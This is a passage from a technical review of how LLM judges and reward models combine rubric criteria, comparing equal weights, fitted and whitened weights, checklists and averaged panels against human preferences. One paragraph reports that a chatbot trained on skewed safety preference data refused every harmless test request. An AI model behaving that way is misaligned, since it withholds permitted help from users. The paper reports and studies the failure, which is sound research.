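| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights from comparing criteria | End-to-end models, three datasets |
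|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | **78.3%** | 64.9% to 68.6% |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 74.0% | 76.9% | 70.3% to **77.6%** |

Training on the new HelpSteer3 data raised the best end-to-end result on JudgeBench to 73.7%, still below the equal-weight result. But the criterion scores came from a 2026 Gemini model, and with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini as judge, equal weights did worse than all of these reward models. The papers may also have used different pairs from each benchmark. The comparison shows that training data and the ability of the model reading the responses can each shift accuracy by more than the gap between the two approaches, but it provides little evidence about aggregation.

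RubricBench would suit this comparison better than JudgeBench because it has human preference labels, which JudgeBench lacks. It also supplies expert criteria. The result would still depend on who wrote the criteria. A reward model with an accuracy of 65% would score far below equal weights on the experts' criteria and well above equal weights on the generated ones, even though the criteria are weighted equally in both cases. Researchers who compare equal weights with an end-to-end model therefore have to report where the criteria came from.

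### Qualities that no criterion names

Even a good rubric leaves out most of the ways in which two responses differ. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model find 15 named dimensions that might explain preferences between responses. These dimensions captured about 6% of the variation in the responses' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines.

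Much of the other 94% presumably reflects things like topic and vocabulary, which may not be relevant to preferences. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted new choices more accurately when they steered the model towards the named dimensions. With only a few choices per person, it is hard to learn which of the many differences between two options mattered, so the extra information helps only when there are enough labels. They didn't run this experiment on language model responses, where the named dimensions covered the least.

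OpenAI's experiment shows how an end-to-end model can fail even with many labels. As an alternative to rules, Mu and colleagues added human preference data about safety to the helpfulness reward model. The first chatbot trained this way refused every harmless request in the test, because too few training examples ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. After they corrected the data, it answered 84.7% of harmless requests, while the chatbot trained with the rules answered 97.0%. The chatbot trained with human data was safer (100% compared with 97.3%) but had a lower F1 (91.7% compared with 97.1%).

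The winning system combined rules for what the policy specified with a reward model for everything else. In a separate test on a smaller chatbot, removing the reward model's score on safety-related prompts lowered F1 from 94.1% to 92.7%. That drop is close to the noise in the measurements, so the named criteria may have covered most of what mattered on these prompts. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays, where the reward model would have more to contribute.

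## The judge's overall verdict against the sum of its criteria

An LLM judge that gives an overall verdict reads the whole response, so it can respond to qualities the criteria don't cover, as an end-to-end reward model can. The same judge can also score each criterion separately. Itsverdict can then be compared with the sum of those scores, just as Einhorn compared doctors' overall ratings with a formula based on the features they had coded.

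### How closely a judge follows its own scores

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a judge's overall verdict follows from its own criterion scores. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries in which a judge compares each model's response with a baseline model's. In a single reply, the judge first rates which response is better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-step scale for each. It then gives an overall verdict on the same scale, after being instructed to consider how much each criterion should count for the task.

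For comparison $i$, let $f_{ij}$ be the score on criterion $j$ and $o_i$ the overall verdict. The regression is

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

A second version adds the square of each score and the product of each pair to allow for curves and interactions. Feuer and colleagues call the higher of the two R² values "schematic adherence", which would be 1 if the verdict followed exactly from the scores.

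| Judge | R², linear | R², with curves and interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | **0.74** |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.13 |

Nonlinear and interaction terms add only 0.02 to 0.04, so insofar as these judges follow their scores, they roughly add them up. The low values are surprising because the judges had just written the scores down and were told to consider nothing else.

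Missing data explain a little of this. Feuer and colleagues recorded a tie whenever they could not extract a score from a reply, which happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's criterion scores in the first two settings. If such failures occur at random and a tie is close to the average score, they lower R² by about the same percentage as the share of scores that are missing. That would reduce an R² of 0.70 to about 0.60, but not to 0.10.

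### Noise, or information the criteria miss

A low R² can mean that the verdict is erratic, in which case adding up the scores would remove the noise. It can also mean that the verdict reflects something relevant that the criteria don't cover, for example that a poem is dull even though it is correct, complete, safe, concise and varied in style.

Only human labels can separate these readings. Let $L$ be the part of the verdict that the linear regression predicts and $e$ the remainder. If $r_o$, $r_L$ and $r_e$ are the correlations of the verdict, the predicted part and the remainder with people's preferences, then

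$$r_o = \sqrt{R^2}\; r_L + \sqrt{1-R^2}\; r_e$$

If the remainder is pure noise, $r_e$ is zero and the predicted part tracks people's preferences better than the verdict does. With GPT-4o-mini's linear R² of 0.70, if the verdict correlated 0.40 with preferences, the predicted part would correlate 0.48. With an R² of 0.10 and a verdict correlation of 0.20, the predicted part would correlate 0.63.

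The verdict does better if the remainder contains enough information:

$$\frac{r_e}{r_L} > \frac{1-\sqrt{R^2}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

If a judge's criterion scores explain 70% of the variance in its overall verdict (R² = 0.70), the unexplained part has to correlate with people's preferences only 0.30 times as strongly as the explained part for the verdict to predict those preferences as well as the summed scores do. At an R² of 0.10, it has to correlate 0.72 times as strongly. The overall verdict may therefore predict preferences better than the sum even when the judge mostly follows its scores, but if the judge ignores them, the unexplained part has to be very informative.

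A third possibility is that the judge changes the weights from task to task, as the prompt invites it to. Suppose it applies its chosen weights perfectly but is equally likely to choose any division of weight among the five criteria. A single regression across all tasks would then have an R² of 0.6 if the criteria are uncorrelated and 0.9 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Changing weights could therefore account for much of the variance left unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, but probably not for DeepSeek.

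Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained share as a failure to apply the rubric. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) goes further. It treats $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ as a measure of bias and limits it by shrinking the scores and adding random noise. This makes sense for a benchmark designer who wants the stated rubric to decide the result. But neither paper shows whether the unexplained share helps predict what people prefer, because the first has no human labels and the second compares its corrected scores with the judges' original ones.

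The choice between the overall verdict and the sum of the criteria matters less when the aim is to rank models. After the benchmark converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into one rating per model, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in those ratings. Feuer and colleagues object that the conversion hides uncertainty. Any average over hundreds of queries has a similar effect, because it cancels both noise and useful information specific to single queries.

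### Checklists against a single rating

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides the most extensive test against human ratings. For each quality, such as fluency, people chose aspects to check, such as grammar and formatting, and wrote yes-or-no questions about them. GPT-4o then added more questions and filtered out duplicates. The score is the share of questions the judge answers "yes", with every question weighted equally. In the rival method, G-Eval, the same judge gives the quality a single rating.

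Lee and colleagues ran both methods with 12 judges on news summaries and chatbot replies that people had rated for four qualities each. The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings for five of the judges, and the average for all 12.

| Judge | Summaries, one rating | Summaries, checklist | Replies, one rating | Replies, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | **0.55** | 0.64 | **0.65** |
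| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | **0.52** | 0.59 | **0.63** |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | **0.50** | 0.52 | **0.64** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | **0.41** | 0.11 | **0.46** |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | **0.45** | **0.58** | 0.47 |
| Average of 12 judges | 0.40 | **0.48** | 0.48 | **0.56** |

The checklist did better than the single rating with all 12 judges on summaries and with 10 of 12 on replies. Its lead was larger when the single rating did worse. On summaries, the three judges whose single ratings already correlated at least 0.50 with people's gained only 0.01 to 0.03, while the three lowest gained 0.17 to 0.27. Asking judges to explain their rating before giving it raised the average correlation on summaries only from 0.40 to 0.41, so the extra writing doesn't explain the checklist's lead.

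Two other differences might explain the gap between the checklist and the single rating. The checklist tells the judge in detail what to look for, which the single rating's prompt does not. The single rating is also one printed number on a short scale, while the share of "yes" answers to 20 questions can take 21 values. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that replacing a printed overall score with the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, can add several points of accuracy by breaking ties. A fairer test would give the judge the checklist, ask for one rating, and compute that rating from the probabilities.

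These experiments also compare a rating of one quality with the summed answers to narrower questions about it. They don't test whether adding up scores for fluency, coherence and other qualities predicts which summary people prefer overall. *AutoChecklist* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.82, between scores from CheckEval's fluency checklist and experts' ratings of 100 summaries, with GPT-5 answering the questions. It is unclear how much of that correlation is due to the checklist, because GPT-5 wasn't also asked to give each summary one overall fluency rating for comparison.

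*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) compared several methods using the same judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and the same evidence. The judge read logs of AI agents carrying out tasks such as analysing sales data. Five annotators rated the agents' progress in 96 logs from 12 tasks and compared logs from the same task.

One method was TICK, in which a language model writes yes-or-no questions for each instruction. Qin and colleagues' own checklist also ties every question to a passage in the task description and leaves out questions that can't be answered from the log. In both, the score is the share of "yes" answers.

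| Method | Agreement with people on pairs | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues' checklist | **73.0%** | **0.38** |
| TICK | 69.1% | 0.16 |
| One overall score from 0 to 10 | 61.3% | 0.22 |
| Five generic questions for every task | 56.9% | 0.13 |

The generic questions did worse than the overall score, so splitting a judgment into parts isn't enough by itself to improve on that score. TICK beat the overall score on pairs but not on ratings, possibly because each pair compares logs from the same task, while ratings are also compared across tasks. Meeting 70% of an easy checklist may represent less progress than meeting 50% of a hard one, and the share of "yes" answers doesn't account for that difference in difficulty.

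The pairwise figures leave out ties, which inflates the agreement of a method that often ties on difficult pairs. Qin and colleagues' checklist tied on 27 of 69 pairs in a separate benchmark. If it tied at that rate here and ties earned half credit, its agreement with people would be 64%, still slightly higher than the overall score's, even if the overall score never tied. With only 12 tasks, such a small lead could be due to chance. The confidence intervals for the two correlations with ratings also overlap widely.

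Hashemi and colleagues found a similar result in conversations with real users, where the network that treated every annotator alike predicted satisfaction better than the judge's overall score alone. However, that network used fitted weights and included the overall score among its inputs.

### One score from a judge that has read the rubric

Researchers can combine the two approaches by showing the judge the whole rubric and letting it do the aggregation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this implicit aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

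The explicit version uses hand-set weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge sees the same criteria and their labels and rates the response from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model with each kind of score as the reward, then tested it on medical and scientific questions. The implicit version, in which the judge gives one overall score, had the strongest results overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one, which vetoes are meant to prevent. A judge that gives one overall score can also prevent this by scoring an answer low when it misses a critical criterion.

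The two versions also use different scales. The implicit version gives a ten-point rating, while the other gives yes-or-no verdicts, so the implicit version may have done better because its scale allowed partial credit. The outcome was the quality of a trained model's answers, as graded by another language model, rather than agreement with people.

A separate experiment in the same paper concerns preferences but doesn't test the sum of the criteria. For about 3,000 health questions, Gunjal and colleagues paired an answer approved by clinicians with a version that a language model had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and small judges improved the most. Although clinicians approved one of the answers, nobody chose between the two, and a deliberate flaw may be easier to find with a checklist than an ordinary weakness.

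Importance labels made little difference to the implicit version. A model trained without them scored 38.8% on 1,000 health questions, compared with 37.2% with them. The judge may have weighted the criteria appropriately without labels. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were worth including.

An overall judgment can also beat a detailed one when the details cover the wrong things. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference text fully supported, partly supported or didn't support an answer. Incomplete answers counted as partly supported. In one version, the judge listed the answer's claims and checked each against the reference. In another, it applied a short rubric to the whole answer.

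On ASQA, a dataset of questions with several correct answers, the overall judgment was 7 to 16 points more accurate than checking the answer's claims, for all four judges. A list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out. Listing the claims in the reference instead, and checking whether the answer covered them, was 13 to 21 points more accurate than the overall judgment. On common misconceptions, where the problem is a false claim rather than an omission, checking the answer's claims was slightly more accurate than the overall judgment.

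Zhang built the labels from the reference texts, so they apply a strict standard of completeness. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, more leniently, checking the answer's claims did better than the overall judgment for every judge. The judge gave the final label itself in all versions, so the comparison is evidence about what to check, not about adding up the results.

### When judges agree with one another

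*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás et al., 2026) used three judges from different companies to rank 16 language models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. With overall scores from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most ranked only seven models the same. With equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, they agreed on 14. With about a third of the criteria removed, all three judges agreed on all 16.

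The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the rankings from overall scores already had an average correlation of 0.986, and most of the disagreements were between models ranked next to each other. The perfect result depends on filters that used the same judges and the same 16 models. One filter, for example, deleted criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. The 14 matching places before filtering are therefore fairer evidence.

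Malaquias Junior and colleagues measured agreement between judges but did not test whether the judges agree with people. Shared criteria can lead three judges to the same ranking even if people would rank the models differently. GPT-5.2, one of the 16 models ranked, wrote the criteria after seeing three model responses, including its own.

### Are language models bad at combining?

Dawes argued that people choose and code information well but combine it badly. Language models seem to have trouble with the earlier step of choosing criteria. On RubricBench, equal weights did far worse with criteria written by a language model than with criteria written by experts. Gunjal and colleagues also found that model-written rubrics worked better in training when the model could consult a good reference answer, scoring 35.9% with the answer and 32.0% without it.

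LLM judges can also score individual criteria badly. GPT-3.5's scores for redundancy and conciseness were almost unrelated to people's scores. Newer judges do better, but in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three of them still got about a quarter of their verdicts on chemistry answers wrong. Judging all the criteria together instead of one at a time changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.2 points, and none of the differences was clear. Adding up wrong verdicts doesn't correct them, although it helps if the errors are independent.

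The evidence on combining criteria is less direct. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that LLM judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were, and far more than crowd workers. A formula may therefore have less random variation to remove than it did with admissions officers. But a judge that always gives the same verdict on one pair can still weigh the criteria differently on the next for no good reason. Yu and Kuncel's simulations concerned this inconsistency across pairs, which repeating the same question doesn't measure.

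Some of the judges' errors are systematic. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2025) examined judges of mathematical answers and predicted 70% to 75% of their verdicts from simple features of the text, such as parts of speech. The judges tended to favour answers from stronger models even when those answers were wrong. A formula fitted to such a judge's verdicts could reproduce the same bias, because fitting removes only random errors.

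The scores may also leave out information that the judge represents internally. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared judges' scores with their internal activity. In Gemma 3, coherence and relevance shared the most internal features, but coherence and fluency scores agreed most. Agreement between scores therefore doesn't show which qualities a judge separates internally. An overall verdict might use distinctions that are missing from the scores, but the comparison doesn't show that it does.

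### Replacing a judge with a model of its own verdicts

Bootstrapping the judge, as psychologists did with clinicians, would test Dawes's explanation directly. This means regressing the judge's verdicts on its criterion scores, then comparing both the regression's predictions and the verdicts with people's choices. Feuer and colleagues ran the regression but did not make the comparison. The model in *From Calculation to Adjudication* imitates judges using features of the text rather than the judges' criterion scores, and the checklist studies don't model the judge.

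The second half would be easy to carry out. A researcher could take response pairs with human choices, collect criterion scores and an overall verdict from one judge, and fit the regression on other pairs, which need no human labels. The researcher could then compare how well four rules predict the human choices: the verdict, the regression's prediction of the verdict, equal weights, and random positive weights.

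If the imitation predicted human preferences better than the verdict, the judge would be combining its scores erratically. If random weights did as well as the imitation, the judge's weights would be no more useful than the clinicians' were. If adding the verdict to the criterion scores improved predictions on new pairs, even after allowing for nonlinear effects, interactions and the type of prompt, the verdict would contain information missing from the criterion scores.

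## Tests with distorted, redundant or jointly mistaken judges

A judge's scores can change even when the responses stay the same. If a developer rewords the prompt or a company updates the model behind the judge, truthfulness scores that used to average 3.0 may now average 2.6. Sprejer and colleagues simulated this drift in their ten judges by making them harsher or more generous, pulling their scores towards the middle of the scale, or moving the scores up or down. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its R². The fitted aggregators stayed fairly stable, and the additive model was the most stable.

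### What the drift test measures

R² can fall without any change in the ranking. The plain mean started at 0.498, so a 40% loss is about 0.20. If the mean's predictions originally had the right average, shifting them all by 0.45 standard deviations of the ratings would cause a loss that large. If that standard deviation is 2 points on the raters' ten-point scale, the shift is 0.36 points on the judges' scale from 0 to 4.

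Rescaling judges' scores nonlinearly can change which response has the higher total. Suppose two judges become harsher, so that a score of $x$ becomes $x^2/4$. Response A had scores of 4 and 1, and response B had 3 and 2.5, so B led by 5.5 to 5. After the change, A leads by 4.25 to 3.8, even though each judge still ranks the two responses as before. Sprejer and colleagues reported only R² for this test, so it is unclear how many pairs changed order.

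They also don't say directly whether they retrained the fitted aggregators on the distorted scores, but they imply it by attributing the stability to calibration that the models learn for each judge during training. The linear regression results also suggest this. If every judge's score rises by $c$, a regression with fixed weights raises its prediction by $c$ times the sum of the weights, so the shift distorts it much as it distorts the plain mean. But linear regression stayed stable under most of the distortions, so they probably refitted it or at least restandardized its inputs.

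The test therefore seems to compare retrained models with an average that nobody adjusted. Retraining after drift requires rerunning the changed judge on the labelled examples and refitting the weights. Adjusting the equally weighted average requires only a fresh batch of unlabelled responses. Standardizing each judge's scores within the batch removes any shift or stretch. Replacing each score with its rank in the batch removes every distortion that preserves a judge's ordering, including the bend in the example. Sprejer and colleagues tested neither method. Both fail if the judge changes partway through a batch, and ranking also discards the size of the gaps between responses.

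Drift in a single judge usually has little effect on the ranking. Adding a constant to all of the judge's scores doesn't change the ranking at all. If the spread of scores from one of ten equally important, uncorrelated judges halves, that judge's influence also halves, and about 5% of pairs change order.

Real LLM judges use rating scales differently from people. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) tested 23 language models on 631 debate speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. The stronger judges often ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B gave human experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. This is closer to stretching the scale than to lowering every score equally, and it keeps the two groups in the same order.

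*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes 17% of the variation in scores to differences in judges' overall severity and another 14% to their differing views of particular essays. Differences in severity don't affect the ranking when every judge scores every essay, but differences over particular essays can change it.

### Corrupted training labels

Sprejer and colleagues also corrupted some of the simulated raters, which can harm only the fitted aggregators because the plain mean uses no labels. The corrupted raters consistently rated up to 2 points too high or too low, added random errors of up to 3 points, or squeezed their ratings from the range 0–10 into 2–8. Random errors did little damage, and R² stayed above 0.50 with 30% of the raters corrupted. With half of them corrupted, consistent bias and squeezed ratings pushed R² below 0.40, so the plain mean, at 0.498,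 would be the better choice by this measure.

Some of this loss also comes from the scale. Squeezing turns a rating $y$ into $2 + 0.6y$. If a random half of the labels are squeezed, an aggregator fitted by least squares predicts roughly $1 + 0.8p$, where $p$ is what it would have predicted from clean labels. These predictions are wrong, but they put every pair in the same order as $p$ does.

Raters who favour an irrelevant quality, such as length, would do more damage, but the experiment doesn't include them. A fitted aggregator would learn from their labels to put more weight on criteria whose scores rise with length, and collecting more labels from the same raters would only strengthen the pattern. Equal weights would keep any length bias the judges already had, but wouldn't add to it.

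### How strongly criterion scores correlate

Criteria with different names often receive similar scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that correlations between trait scores averaged 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Human raters' trait scores had similar correlations, 0.54 to 0.74 on one set of essays, so much of the overlap probably comes from good writers being good at several things.

The rest may be halo, which occurs when a rater's general impression affects every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured halo as the correlation that remained between traits after a statistical model accounted for essay quality. It averaged 0.26 across 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it was almost zero on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. If errors on ten criteria correlate at 0.26, averaging the ten scores leaves a third of the error variance, compared with a tenth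 if the errors are independent. In its main runs, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* scores each criterion in a separate query to avoid halo.

Sometimes most of the criteria in a rubric measure nearly the same thing. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), a Llama 3 judge ranked summaries of Java code on five criteria. The rankings on accuracy, adequacy, code context and design pattern correlated with the overall ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while the conciseness ranking correlated with it at 0.40. If the overall ranking follows an equally weighted sum, the first four criteria correlate at about 0.82 with one another and at only 0.15 with conciseness. Conciseness would then have much less than a fifth of the influence on the overall ranking, despite having a fifth of the weight.

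High correlations make the choice of weights less important, as the earlier calculations showed, but they also limit what extra criteria can contribute. If each criterion has a correlation of $r_1$ with people's ratings and the criteria correlate at $\bar r$ with one another, the sum of $K$ criteria has a correlation of

$$r_K = r_1\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\bar r}}$$

With $r_1$ at 0.30 and $\bar r$ at 0.5, three criteria reach a correlation of 0.37, ten reach 0.40, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.42. Two rubrics may therefore predict equally well under any weights because neither measures much beyond a general impression.

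A criterion that correlates with others can still matter as a veto. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) examined scores on five criteria for 210 attempts at consulting tasks. Scores for data integrity and correct execution had a correlation of 0.74, and the five criteria seemed to measure only two or three distinct qualities. Yet each criterion affected some decisions to accept or reject the work, and three did so mainly by blocking attempts that fell below a threshold.

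### Whitened weights

If two criteria overlap, an equally weighted sum counts their shared part twice. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, reduce this with weights that need no labels:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the table of covariances between criteria, which equal their correlations once the criteria have equal spreads, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The formula converts the criteria into uncorrelated versions of themselves (a step called whitening), weights those equally, and converts the result back into weights on the original criteria.

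Suppose two of three criteria correlate at 0.9 and the third is independent of both. The correlated criteria share an eigenvalue of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, so whitening gives each of them a weight of $1/\sqrt{1.9} = 0.73$ and the third a weight of 1. If response A leads by one standard deviation on each correlated criterion and response B leads by 1.6 on the third, A wins by 2 to 1.6 under equal weights, but B wins by 1.6 to 1.45 under whitened weights.

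Whitening only partly removes the double counting. The overlapping pair supplies 79% of the variance of the total under equal weights and 67% under whitened weights. Averaging the pair into one criterion first would reduce its share to about half. If every pair of criteria has the same correlation, whitening leaves the weights equal, however high the correlation is.

Shen and colleagues tested the weights on yes-or-no criteria that a language model had written and then repeatedly split into narrower ones. They used PPE, which has about 10,200 human choices from the website Chatbot Arena, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where the better response is the correct one. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent.

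| Judge and benchmark | No rubric | Equal weights | Weights stated by a language model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | **73.7** |
| Llama-3.1-405B, PPE | 66.9 | 68.2 | 69.7 | **70.9** |
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6 | 70.0 | 72.4 | **73.3** |
| Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 57.4 | 61.1 | 63.5 | **64.8** |

Whitened weights beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points. The gain on JudgeBench with GPT-4o is only about 12 pairs, but PPE is large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that equal weights can lose accuracy on human preferences when a rubric has about 20 overlapping criteria. Yang and colleagues found a smaller gain from whitening, and Qian and colleagues found no clear gain from allowing for correlation.

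Some of the gain from whitening could come from breaking ties, as with other unequal weights. If the better response meets each of 20 independent yes-or-no criteria with probability 0.7 and the worse response with probability 0.6, as assumed earlier, the two tie in about 11% of pairs under equal weights. If ties count as errors, breaking them at random would add about 5 points, more than whitening did. Shen and colleagues don't explain how they scored ties.

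Another of their experiments supports the idea that redundancy hurts equal weights. When they let the language model propose criteria for longer, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but stayed at about 73% with whitened weights. However, the results for shorter runs also fluctuated by a few points, as expected with 350 pairs. The main results use the stopping point that scored highest on this same benchmark.

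Whitening also gives more weight to any criterion that is unrelated to the rest, whether or not people care about it. On the Java summaries, conciseness would get about 1.75 times the weight of each of the other four criteria. That would improve predictions of human preferences if people value conciseness and the rubric gives it too little weight, but worsen them if people don't value it.

A criterion with the wrong sign is especially dangerous because, if it correlates at −0.9 with a good criterion, both get weights of 3.2, which mostly magnifies the small differences between them. Shen and colleagues try to prevent this by first discarding criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. They acknowledge that this check can remove valid criteria, for example when people prefer brevity or caution.

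If a developer also has to estimate the correlations from the eight responses the method samples for each prompt, the correlation matrix for 20 criteria has no inverse, so the weights will depend on how the developer adjusts the matrix to make it invertible.

The choice of criteria mattered more than the weights here too. When the language model wrote its criteria after seeing responses from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, equal weights scored 70.0% on JudgeBench. When it saw responses from GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, equal weights scored 54.3%, and whitening raised that only to 60.3%. A stronger model's responses may have contained more correct answers, which the criteria could then check for.

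### Averaging judges that share a mistake

Developers often average scores from several language models, hoping that the models' biases will cancel. The formula for adding criteria also applies to adding judges, and averaging does not remove the errors that the models share.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models rated each answer. On linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was 0.36 both between two models and between two people, but only 0.21 between a model and a person. The models' shared judgments therefore differed in part from people's.

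A fair comparison of judges with people must measure both against the same target, because an average of three ratings is easier to predict than one rating. On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check, a judge's ratings correlate at 0.42 with one person's and at 0.52 with the average of three people's. People's ratings correlate at 0.47 with one another, so using the 0.52 figure would wrongly rank judges above people. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two.

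The table shows their results as correlations, converted from the angles they report. The last two columns are estimates from the formula above, which comes within 0.02 of the results for five judges.

| Quality | One judge | Five judges averaged | One person | Unlimited judges | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
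| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Averaging helped a lot, and on task quality two judges were enough to beat one person. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these judges would match one person on hallucinations or linguistic acceptability. But they assume that each added judge brings a fixed fraction of the previous improvement, and the improvements on linguistic acceptability shrink more slowly than that. By the formula, about eight similar judges would match one person on hallucinations, and a large panel would come close on linguistic acceptability.

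One person is a low standard for a panel, though. The average of many people would reach 0.72 or more on every quality. On the two subjective qualities, that is far above any average of these judges, and the remaining gap is the error the models share.

Fitted weights did little to close the gap. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted human ratings from all the judges' scores. In cross-validation, it explained 45% of the variation in task quality and about 20% in each of the other two. If the target was the average of the three people's ratings, the plain average of five judges would explain about 45%, 17% and 20%, so weighting the judges unequally added almost nothing.

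The gap looked even wider in a second dataset, where people and 14 models chose between answers to health questions. Agreement beyond chance was 0.45 between models and 0.13 between models and people. This dataset doesn't identify individual human raters, so some of the gap may come from people disagreeing with one another.

On the same health questions, showing a judge examples that people had rated helped more than rescaling its scores. One trained judge with such examples in its prompt reached a correlation of 0.18 with human ratings, while three untrained judges averaged 0.08. A correlation of 0.18 is still low, and only one model was tested this way.

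### When one judge beats the average

Averaging can also hurt when some judges are much better than others. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models which project in every pair among 30 live Kickstarter projects would raise more money. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the final results, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. Averaging the two best models gave 0.77, but the gain was within the noise. Every larger group they tried did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

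For two judges with accuracies $r_1 > r_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the average beats the better judge only if

$$\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \sqrt{2+2\rho}-1$$

If two judges' scores correlate at 0.5, the weaker judge must be at least 73% as accurate as the better one for their average to beat the better judge alone. The best human forecaster in the study reached a correlation of 0.45, only 61% of Gemini's. Averaging their forecasts gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone.

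However, Csaszar and colleagues could identify the best model only after the projects had closed. A developer has to choose beforehand, and choosing one judge is an extreme form of fitted weighting that needs labels. When they repeated the experiment on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy ranking correlated only 0.54 with the ranking from the first experiment. The models were also predicting money raised, so the result provides little direct evidence about preferences between responses.

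For the debate speeches, which people rated, Sternlicht and colleagues found that averaging three weak judges improved agreement with the human ratings by 5 points, while averaging the strong judges had no effect. This may be because the weak judges' errors were more random and the strong judges' errors more alike, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

### Votes that allow for dependence

Suppose two judges are near copies, each right 70% of the time, and an independent judge is right 75% of the time. If the copies vote yes and the third judge votes no, a majority vote returns yes. But the second copy adds almost no evidence, so the verdict should follow the third judge, which is more accurate than either copy.

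Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate such dependence from unlabelled votes. An Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, gives the probability of a pattern of votes $J$ when the right answer is $y$:

$$P(J \mid y) \propto \exp\left(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\right)$$

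$J_j$ is 1 if judge $j$ votes yes, $h_j$ reflects that judge's tendency to vote yes, and $W_{jk}$ is positive when two judges vote yes together more often than the right answer alone would explain. If $W$ is the same for both answers, the best rule is still a weighted count of votes. If $W$ differs, agreement between judges is also evidence about which answer is right. In one proof, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the right answer is, but the judges vote together when it is yes and scatter when it is no. A rule that includes products of votes can use that pattern, but no weighted count can.

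Ten judges assessed whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted, assuming independence | Weighted, allowing for dependence | Products of votes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4 | 82.0 | 89.9 | **91.2** |
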